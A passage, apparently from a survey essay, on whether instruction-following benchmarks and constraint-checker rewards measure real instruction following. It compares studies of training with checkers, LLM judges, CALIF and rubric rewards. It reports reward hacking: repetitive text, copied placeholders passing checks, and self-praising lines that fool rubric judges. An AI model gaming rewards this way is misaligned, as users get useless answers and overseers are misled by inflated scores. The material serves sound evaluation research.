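The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how well a test agrees with a repeat of itself. The bold numbers are correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait. They are higher than the correlations between different traits, as expected if the tests measure format and content. But format and content correlate at 0.50 to 0.55 when measured by the same method and at only 0.25 to 0.30 when measured by different methods, so sharing a method also raises the correlation. If the bold numbers had been the lowest in the table, the scores would mostly reflect the method.

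If training has made a model better at formatting, both a judge and a checker should detect the improvement. Compliance with instructions about content should also rise if the model has become better at following instructions in general.

### Results on three rubric-based benchmarks

Yoon and colleagues tested their five IF-RLVR models on three benchmarks that also grade content:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scores |
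|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 prompts, each with 6 to 10 expert-written criteria on average | responses that meet every criterion; criteria met |
| FollowBench | constraints on content, situation, style, format and examples, which accumulate over five levels | responses that satisfy every constraint; constraints satisfied; consecutive levels passed |
| ComplexBench | 1,150 human-written instructions with about four constraints each, some of them conditional or sequential | yes-or-no questions passed on word use, meaning, usefulness and format |

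From AdvancedIF they used only the single-turn requests with multiple requirements. With nine scores for each of five models, there are 45 comparisons between a trained model and its starting point. The trained model did better in 14. The table shows the changes in percentage points on six of the nine scores:

| Model | AdvancedIF, every criterion | FollowBench, every constraint | Word use | Meaning | Usefulness | Format |
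|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −5.6 | −5.7 | −7.8 | −6.2 | −10.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | −0.3 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −4.0 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.8 | −0.6 | −5.3 | −5.1 | −7.7 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | +3.5 | +1.2 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.7 | +5.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.8 | −6.4 | −4.3 | −4.4 | −8.9 | +3.9 |

The last four columns are from ComplexBench, which separates the abilities most clearly. Scores for format, which includes length in this benchmark, improved in four of the five models, while scores for word use, meaning and usefulness fell in all five. Tülu 3 8B gained almost 4 points on format but lost almost 9 on usefulness.

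The format gains are convergent evidence because they appear on new instructions that people wrote for another purpose. But the scoring methods may overlap, since ComplexBench combines rules with GPT-4's judgements, and rules are especially suited to checking format. The gains support part of claim (2), which is about checkable constraints in general. The losses on meaning and usefulness are evidence against claim (3), that the higher IFBench scores reflect a better grasp of what users want.

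The fall in the word-use score is surprising because the training prompts included many keyword constraints. ComplexBench's questions about words may depend more on the content of the answer than a keyword count does.

Qwen3-4B with reasoning is the main exception. It improved on all five scores from AdvancedIF and FollowBench, although the quality of its IFBench responses fell. Training against checkers therefore doesn't always harm performance on broader tests. The smaller reasoning model also fared better after training than the same model without reasoning. Reasoning may let a model satisfy the constraints without making its answer worse, but Yoon and colleagues also trained the reasoning models differently, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response instead of 2,048 and twice the learning rate.

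On AdvancedIF, the share of Tülu's responses that met every criterion rose by 0.8 points, but the share of criteria met fell by 4.7 points. The first score can hide a decline because a response that misses six of eight criteria counts as one failure, the same as a response that misses only one.

### How firm these changes are

Yoon and colleagues repeated each evaluation three times and reported standard deviations. Only 7 of the 14 gains exceed the larger of the two standard deviations involved, compared with 24 of the 31 losses. Tülu's 0.8-point gain on AdvancedIF does not exceed the larger standard deviation.

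These standard deviations measure how much scores vary when the same model answers the same prompts again, but not how much they vary with the choice of prompts or between training runs. The 3.5-point gain of Qwen3-4B with reasoning on AdvancedIF far exceeds the variation between repeats. But the published percentages are consistent with a test of about 400 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 45 comparisons also overlap, because each benchmark's scores come from one set of responses. The consistent direction of the ComplexBench results is therefore better evidence than the count of 14.

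Yoon and colleagues also trained the same models on the same prompts with a reward that favours responses that remain plausible replies to the request. These versions beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons. They beat the IF-RLVR versions in 41, and all four exceptions were on ComplexBench's format score. Training on checkable constraints can evidently help on broader tests, so most of the harm seems to come from using the checkers' results as the whole reward.

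### Training on IFTrain and on LIFT-Train

*LIFT* provides a second comparison, with a different starting model. It trained Qwen2.5-7B for 180 steps on either IFTrain's constraints or its own LIFT-Train set. Its test, LIFT-Bench, gives 10% of the score for following a document's outline and 90% for meeting the other constraints, including what each section must cover. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with a rough standard error in the last column, calculated from the number of test items as if each were an independent pass or fail.

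| Test | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train | Standard error of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | +5.2 | +1.1 | 2.7 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | +16.0 | +0.8 | 3.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | +2.8 | +39.9 | 2.5 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | −1.8 | +0.9 | 1.7 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | −0.8 | +0.3 | 2.0 |

The researchers conclude that IFTrain lowers performance on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench while LIFT-Train improves it slightly. They published no margins of error for these changes, and all four changes are close to or below one standard error, which is too small to establish either conclusion. Because the models answered the same prompts before and after training, the true standard errors may be somewhat smaller than those in the table, but variation between training runs would increase them.

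IFTrain raised the score on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar checkable constraints, by 16 points, more than four standard errors. On AdvancedIF, which uses expert-written criteria, the 95% interval for its effect runs from about −5.1 to +1.5 points. The large gain on IFBench therefore brought little or no improvement on AdvancedIF.

LIFT-Train raised scores by 40 points on LIFT-Bench but by about 1 point on AdvancedIF. Training used LIFT-Bench's scoring function as the reward, and the model could practise on the same kind of document that the benchmark uses. Even when the reward includes content, a rubric-based score can rise far more than performance on other tests.

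Some of the gains from training on LIFT-Train carry over between task types within LIFT-Bench. The test has section-level tasks and "flat" tasks, which have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole document. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a larger model, on one kind at a time. Training on section-level tasks alone raised its score on flat tasks from 0.604 to 0.805, compared with 0.896 after training on both kinds. Training on flat tasks alone raised its section-level score from 0.691 to 0.798, compared with 0.919 after training on both. Training only on the other kind of task therefore produced about 69% of the gain from training on both for flat tasks, and about 47% for section-level tasks.

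### When the scope of a constraint changes the ranking

IFEval and IFBench check every constraint against the whole response. The LIFT researchers found that this choice affects which models look best:

| Model | Section-level score | Whole-document score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-A95B | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

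Among the nine models in the main comparison, GPT-5.5 came first on section-level tasks but fifth on whole-document tasks, while Qwen3.8 rose from seventh to third. The whole-document averages have 95% intervals of 0.03 to 0.04 either way, so the order of the models scoring between 0.71 and 0.73 is uncertain. But GPT-5.5 clearly fell behind Kimi K3 and DeepSeek, and its 37-point lead over GPT-5 nano on section-level tasks disappeared on whole-document tasks.

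The number of constraints doesn't explain the lower whole-document scores. When the researchers compared only tasks with at most ten constraints, all but one model still did significantly worse on the flat ones. Contradictory constraints might be part of the reason, since the program that generates the tasks doesn't check constraints against one another, and flat tasks apply them all to the same text.

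In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two formats are different methods of measuring much the same trait, and the method evidently affects the result. A model's rank on IFEval or IFBench may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would handle instructions for separate parts of a report.

### Errors by the judges

A judge can grade content that code can't, but it makes mistakes of its own. The LIFT researchers had people label 305 pairs of a constraint and a response, then compared the labels with the verdicts of their judge, Gemma-4-31B:

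| People's verdict | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (227) | 221 | 6 |
| Not satisfied (78) | 45 | 33 |

The judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.73. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that the judge finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class. The judge's F1 was about 0.90 for satisfied constraints and 0.56 for unsatisfied ones. It passed 45 of the 78 responses that people had rejected.

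Such leniency makes differences between models look smaller. If a model truly satisfies a share $t$ of the constraints, and the judge makes errors at these rates, the expected score is

$$\frac{221}{227}\,t+\frac{45}{78}\,(1-t)\approx 0.58+0.40\,t$$

An improvement from 50% to 60% would then appear as an increase of only 4 points, from about 78% to 82%. The exact rates are uncertain, because the researchers chose the pairs partly by another judge's verdicts. If AdvancedIF's judge were similarly lenient, small measured gains or losses there could correspond to larger real ones.

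The judge's errors matter more when it also supplies the training reward, as it did for LIFT-Train. The model can then learn to write responses that the judge wrongly accepts, and the test won't detect this because it uses the same judge. Human ratings of responses from before and after training could show how much of the 40-point gain reflects better instruction following.

Better test design improved Gemma's judgments. When it saw the full prompt and the full document, it accepted 292 of the 305 pairs, and its macro-F1 was only 0.54. When it saw just the relevant passage and a short description of the request, its macro-F1 rose to 0.73. Judges' accuracy also depends on the dataset. *ReIFE* (2024), which compared 38 models as judges of instruction following, found that Llama 3.1 405B was about 84% accurate but that average accuracy differed widely between datasets.

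### Whether instruction following is separate from general ability

Correlations between benchmark scores across many models are another kind of evidence. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying variables, called factors, that would explain why the scores rise and fall together. When there is only one factor, a benchmark's loading is its correlation with that factor, and the squared loading is the share of the variation in the benchmark's scores that the factor explains.

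*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variation. IFBench had a loading of 0.861 on this factor, close to the 0.870 of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The factor therefore accounts for about 74% of the variation in IFBench scores. The remaining 26% could come from chance, targeted training and any distinct skill at following constraints. This is weak evidence of discriminant validity, because a test of instruction following should be easier to tell apart from a test of mathematics.

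IFEval was not among the ten, but it does appear in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), a study of a public leaderboard of open models. Its loading on the general factor was only about 0.59, so that factor explained about 35% of the variation in IFEval scores. The study also found negative correlations between IFEval and two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, and attributes them to the nature of the tasks, since IFEval's instructions are largely independent of a response's content. Another possible reason is training. Training on constraint data can raise a model's IFEval score without improving its grasp of science, and open models differ widely in how much of that data they were trained on.

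A broader set of tasks can produce more factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including one labelled "Instruction following & generation". That label doesn't show that the factor is the ability IFEval is meant to measure. Language models chose the labels based on summaries of the main tasks, and one task on this factor tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods.

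Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a general factor is often a proxy for model size, so it may not be an ability. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks and found that a statistical model fit the results better when it let size influence several separate abilities. The tasks did not include IFEval, but the argument could also apply to IFBench.

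Comparing models trained from similar starting points removes much of the effect of model size. *Chasing Random* (2024) compared methods of selecting fine-tuning data in this way and found little or no correlation between IFEval accuracy and win rates on AlpacaEval's ordinary requests. The models may have been too similar for a correlation to show, but the result provides no convergent evidence that both benchmarks measure instruction following.

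None of these correlations predicts what targeted training will do. Height and vocabulary are correlated among children because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. Similarly, a high loading for IFBench describes how models differ from one another, and targeted training could still improve IFBench scores and nothing else.

### Instructions that go against training habits

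Models also learn habits from training, such as presenting advice as a list, that a user may not want. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can follow instructions that go against such habits, using 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. The prompts fall into eight types. One prompt asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without a list or separate paragraphs. Another asks for answers to ten easy questions, with exactly five of them wrong.

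Some models ranked much lower on this test than on IFEval. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a large open model without a reasoning mode, fell from 5th to 15th. A separate version that reasons first did better overall:

| English prompts | Instruct version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 40.3 | 54.2 |
| Code without comments | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Unusual formatting | 21.7 | 57.9 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 21.9 | 58.4 |
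| Flawed questions | 34.8 | 5.9 |

The formatting result bears on claim (2). A model near the top on IFEval usually failed constraints on list markers and paragraph breaks, which are verifiable because a short program could check them. Only 41 English prompts are of this type, but the standard error of about 6 points is too small to explain such a low score. The result fits the researchers' view that fine-tuning on well-organised answers makes other formats harder to produce, though they didn't test this by changing the training.

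The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Grading accuracy is less of a concern here than for LIFT, because choosing a judge for each type and refining its prompts raised agreement with human-verified scores from 88% to 98%.

The overall ranking is harder to interpret because the eight types don't all test whether a model follows instructions. In the "flawed questions" type, a typical prompt asks how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days and offers four wrong answers. A model passes if it points out the mistake and fails if it picks an option, as the format implies it should. The reasoning version's 5.9% on this type lowers its overall score but isn't evidence that the model ignores users' instructions.

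## Rewards and test designs that count the request as well as the constraint

IF-RLVR usually made models better at following format constraints but less useful. The cause could be the synthetic training data, with its thousands of prompts about word limits and brackets, or the reward, which depends only on the checkers. When researchers changed the reward but kept the prompts, most of the harm disappeared and scores on broader tests often rose, so the reward seems to be the main cause. However, the new rewards also lost more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction.

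### Adding a preference model to the checkers

Pyatkin and colleagues combined the checkers with a preference model, which is trained on comparisons between responses to score how good a response is. With $V$ the reward from the checkers and $S$ the preference model's score, the combined reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

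The threshold of 7 is roughly the preference model's average score. If $V$ counts the constraints passed, a response that passes three checks and scores above 7 gets a reward of 4, while one that passes four and scores below 7 gets 3.5. Scoring above the threshold therefore adds as much reward as passing one and a half more constraints. But an excellent answer that passes no checks gets 0, and a poor one that passes a single check gets 0.5.

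| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checkers alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

With the mixed reward, the model lost 1.9 points on AlpacaEval's ordinary requests instead of 12.2. It gained 5.0 points on IFEval instead of 11.1, but only 4.5 on IFBench instead of 19.1. The IFBench gain was measured on 300 prompts and is not much larger than its standard error of about 3.7 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the mixed-reward run sampled 8 responses per prompt instead of the usual 16 and its scores come from step 1,100. A longer run might have gained more.

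### Checking the user's intent

With IntentCheck, their language model judge of the user's intent, Guo and colleagues made answering the request a condition of any reward. For an instruction $I$ and a response $y$,

$$R(I,y)=T(I,y)\prod_{s}s(I,y)\prod_{c}c(I,y)$$

where $T$ is the verdict on intent, each $s$ is a check by code, and each $c$ is a language model's verdict on a criterion such as writing style. All of them are 0 or 1, so one failure makes the reward zero. A copied placeholder such as `<<title>>` still passes the check for brackets but earns nothing if the judge notices it.

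IntentCheck lowered the hack rate on the trap prompts from 14.53% to 7.60%. The peak of 65.74% came from a run that used only code, so it isn't the baseline for this comparison. Even a 7-billion-parameter judge reduced hacking considerably, and a 32-billion-parameter judge did slightly better.

Scores on FollowBench also rose after training, by 4.15 points for Qwen2.5-32B, 4.07 for Qwen2.5-7B, 3.02 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.01 for Qwen3-8B. These gains may not come from IntentCheck, because they are measured against each model before training, and Guo and colleagues also filtered the training prompts by difficulty and added the language model criteria. The hack rate is more direct evidence of IntentCheck's effect.

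A weak judge can also harm abilities other than instruction following. When Qwen2.5-7B judged its own responses, its average score on 12 tests of general ability fell by 2.25 points, but the average barely changed with the 32B judge.

### A bonus for plausible replies

Yoon and colleagues provide the cleanest test of the cause in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They repeated each of their five controlled runs with the same starting model, prompts and settings, but changed the reward to CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following).

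CALIF uses the original model to estimate whether a response is a plausible reply to the request. Before training, the original model writes two responses to each training prompt, one with the constraints and one without. It then scores both by their average log-likelihood per token given the request alone. Call the first score $\ell_0$ and the second $\ell_1$. During training, a response with log-likelihood $\ell$ that passes a share $r$ of its checks earns

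$$R=\begin{cases}r & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ r+0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[r>0] & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

A response below $\ell_0$ is a less plausible reply than the original model's attempt under the constraints, and it keeps its reward from the checkers but gets no bonus. A response between $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ gets the bonus if it passes at least one check. A response above $\ell_1$ is more predictable than the original model's unconstrained answer, which suggests repetition, and it gets no reward. If $\ell_0$ exceeds $\ell_1$, the reward is $r$ up to $\ell_1$ and zero above it.

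When responses tie on constraints, a bonus of 0.1 decides which of them the model learns from, even beside a reward of up to 1, because GRPO scores each response relative to its group. Suppose four responses pass every check and two of them get the bonus. Their rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives relative scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1.

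| Average of five models | Before | Checkers alone | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction (%) | 26.98 | 44.93 | 34.64 |
| Response quality (1–10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Change in quality on prompts passed before and after | | −1.26 | +0.01 |
| Change in quality on newly passed prompts | | −2.05 | −0.28 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol compared responses directly, it preferred those from CALIF training in 1,065 cases and those from training on the checkers alone in 222, with 213 ties. Asked to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, the CALIF version of Qwen3-1.7B gave the definitions and used the required `!?!?` markers.

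CALIF models scored higher than the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on broader tests, which suggests that they didn't do less harm only because they learned less. CALIF also raised Qwen3-1.7B's constraint satisfaction by 6.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the KL penalty that preserved quality equally well.

Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the bonus to responses that a language model rated above average. The table shows percentages for Tülu 3 8B, trained on the same prompts each time:

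| Reward | AdvancedIF, every criterion | FollowBench, every constraint | ComplexBench, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 65.3 | 58.9 |
| Checkers alone | 28.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Checkers, with the original model as judge | 30.2 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Checkers, with a stronger judge | 28.9 | 63.3 | 55.7 |
| CALIF | 32.9 | 67.9 | 58.6 |

Every reward that counted the request as well as the constraint did better than the checkers alone on all three tests, although the smallest difference could be chance. Training on synthetic constraint prompts therefore doesn't have to make a model narrower.

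Under CALIF, ComplexBench's score for meaning rose by 1.4 to 4.0 points in all five models, while usefulness changed by between −0.9 and +0.6. The models became better at following constraints, including some that code can't check, but remained about as helpful as before. CALIF's design may be part of the reason, since it rewards replies that are about as plausible as the original model's and gives no extra reward for better ones. The results support claim (2), about checkable constraints, more than claim (3), about what users want.

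### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric-based reward can cover the request and its constraints in one list of criteria. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on human-written prompts, with rubrics generated by a model trained on expert examples. A second model judged each response, and the reward was 1 if the response met every criterion and 0 otherwise.

| Llama 4 Maverick | Before | After |
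|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| MultiChallenge (multi-turn conversations) | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The IFEval score hardly changed while the AdvancedIF score rose by 6.7 points, so a developer who tracked only IFEval would have concluded that the training did nothing. This is partly a ceiling effect, but it also means that IFEval can miss improvements in instruction following as well as exaggerate them.

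Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, used rubrics written by experts, with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. In their main experiment the reward was the share of criteria met:

$$R=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}s_c$$

Here $s_c$ is 1 if the judge decides the response meets criterion $c$. After training on about 900 prompts, Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of criteria on held-out prompts, up from 57.9%. Its score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. All the training prompts were single-turn, yet its pass rate on MultiChallenge's instruction-retention tasks rose from 23.6% to 45.7%.

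Partial credit was probably necessary here. The untrained model met 57.9% of criteria, so if criteria were independent, it would meet all 19 in a typical prompt about once in 32,000 attempts, and an all-or-nothing reward would almost always be zero. He and colleagues used shorter rubrics and got better results with an all-or-nothing reward, scoring 58.1 on AdvancedIF compared with 53.6 for partial credit. Their test also gives credit only for meeting every criterion, which favours an all-or-nothing reward.

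AdvancedIF is a less independent test of the ComplexConstraints training than it appears. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, and He and colleagues hired Surge to write AdvancedIF's prompts and rubrics. The individual writers were different, but the two sets may share a house style. MultiChallenge is better evidence, though it comes from a single training run. Rubric training also changed both the prompts and the reward, so it's unclear which produced the gains. Counting content in the reward doesn't guarantee broad gains, since training on LIFT-Train did so and barely changed scores on other tests.

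### New shortcuts

Each of these rewards is still a proxy for what the user wants, and models can learn to exploit it. Yoon and colleagues showed this by removing parts of CALIF. In the "direct bonus" version, the bonus grows with the response's likelihood given the request.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
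| Checkers alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checkers and direct bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

This bonus led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. The share of distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Quality was lower than with the checkers alone, although the bonus was meant to protect it. Without the lower bound, very short replies could earn the bonus, and the model wrote even less than with the checkers alone.

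Rubric judges have different weaknesses. In early runs, He and colleagues found that some responses misled the judge into passing them by praising themselves, with lines such as "all instructions are followed". They trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its F1 score for agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every rubric, that the response be free of odd artefacts such as wordy self-evaluation and that its last sentence be complete. They report that this solved the problem, but they base this on reading responses and give no measured rate.

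Mehta and colleagues test each criterion before training. The criterion's writer edits a response so that the correct verdict changes, then checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge failed a poem for the phrase "his heart", so the writer defined alliteration more precisely. This procedure catches mistakes the writer can anticipate, but training may reveal others.

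### What the remedies cost

CALIF kept 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction on IFBench (7.66 of 17.95 points), and the preference model kept 24%. The loss from IntentCheck is harder to calculate, but the best model trained with it scored only 2.6 points lower on IFEval than the model trained without it.

These losses matter only if the missing passes would have been useful to someone. A reply of `China` to a request for a chapter of history can pass a check but is useless to the user. Four rewards that counted the request all left Tülu 3 8B with an IFBench score between 26.9 and 30, compared with 44.6 in Pyatkin and colleagues' run with checkers alone. Perhaps most of the gain in that run depended on neglecting the request. Alternatively, the four rewards may be too cautious. For example, a good answer that uses no word twice is unlikely text, so it may fall below CALIF's lower bound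 and miss the bonus. Counting only the responses that both pass the checks and answer the request would help to decide between these explanations.

The remedies also differ in the resources they require. CALIF needs at most one extra pass of the frozen original model over each response and no additional model. IntentCheck needs a capable judge throughout training. Expert rubrics require the most resources, because specialists have to write and review dozens of criteria for each prompt.

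### Reporting both scores and the training

Test makers could make similar changes. Reporting response quality beside constraint satisfaction addresses construct underrepresentation, because the checkers ignore the request. But two separate averages can still mislead. Suppose that model A gives good answers on the 50 prompts it passes and poor ones on the 50 it fails, and that model B does the reverse. Both have 50% constraint satisfaction and the same average quality, but A serves the user fully on half the prompts and B on none. A joint score separates them:

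$$\text{joint score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\,\mathbf{1}[q_i\ge\tau]$$

Here $p_i$ is 1 if response $i$ passes all its checks, $q_i$ is its quality rating and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable rating. Using quality ratings makes the benchmark depend on a judge again, with the errors and cost that Zhou and colleagues designed IFEval to avoid. Publishing the constraint score separately would keep one part that anyone can reproduce exactly.

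Developers could also disclose their targeted training. Pyatkin and colleagues note that many technical reports mention synthetic data for instruction following, but few give as much detail as NVIDIA's on Nemotron-4. A useful disclosure would list the constraint types used in training and state whether the checkers supplied the reward and whether the developers watched the benchmark's scores as they worked. Readers could then tell whether IFBench tested unseen constraints for that model. Scores could still be inflated, but readers would know where to suspect it. Disclosure also depends on honesty and may reveal methods a company would rather keep secret. Giving every model the same extra training, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, avoids relying on developers' statements but requires access to the models' parameters.

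### Private constraints that change

IFBench uses new requests to guard against memorisation, but its constraint types are public, so developers can train models on them. This can produce construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that don't reflect differences in the ability to follow instructions. Keeping the constraint types private and replacing them regularly would address this problem.

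Keeping a test secret makes its errors harder to find. Dong and colleagues could correct 49 of IFEval's prompts only because the prompts and checkers were public. A test maker could reduce this problem by publishing each set of constraints once it is no longer in use. The test may also not stay secret for long, since a company that runs its model on its own servers can record the prompts.

New constraints also make scores hard to compare from year to year. School testers solve this by keeping tests similar and repeating some items. Koretz and Béguin accept that this repetition makes comparisons more precise, but they regard predictable repetition as the core problem behind score inflation.

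### Audit items inside the test

Koretz and Béguin call a test with built-in audit items a "self-monitoring assessment". For language models, this design would let researchers use the same requests for routine and audit items, whereas IFEval and IFBench use different requests.

The first two audit items below follow Koretz and Béguin's categories, and the third extends the idea to the request:

| Item | Example | What a smaller gain than on routine items would suggest |
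|---|---|---|
| Routine | "at least 400 words", in the usual wording | |
| Style audit | the same limit in unusual wording | practice with the template's phrasing |
| Content audit | exactly 16 lines, a type not used before | practice with particular constraint types |
| Request audit | a rating of how well the response answers the request | neglect of the request |

Let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be a model's scores on routine items before and after training, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ its scores on one kind of audit item. The sign of inflation is a positive difference in gains:

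$$D=(R_1-R_0)-(A_1-A_0)$$

Suppose routine scores rise from 80% to 92% and content audit scores from 60% to 64%, so $D$, the difference between the two gains, is 8 points. With 300 routine prompts and 60 audit prompts, its standard error is about 9 points if the samples are independent, which is too large to distinguish $D$ from zero. With 600 audit prompts, it falls to about 4. Adding prompts is easier than adding new constraint types, but 600 prompts built from five new types would still show only how the model handles those five. The starting scores also matter, because a gain from 80% to 92% is not equivalent to one from 60% to 72%. Outside researchers would also need a version of the model from before the training to calculate $D$, and companies rarely release one.

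*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) describes the first three trials of the method, on school mathematics tests in three grades. The trials tested whether audit items could detect inflation that earlier research had documented. In many cases the items worked as expected, despite strong biases towards understating the inflation. An equivalent trial for language models could start by comparing the Tülu 3 model before and after training on checkers alone, where AlpacaEval and the quality ratings have already shown a loss that the constraint scores do not show.
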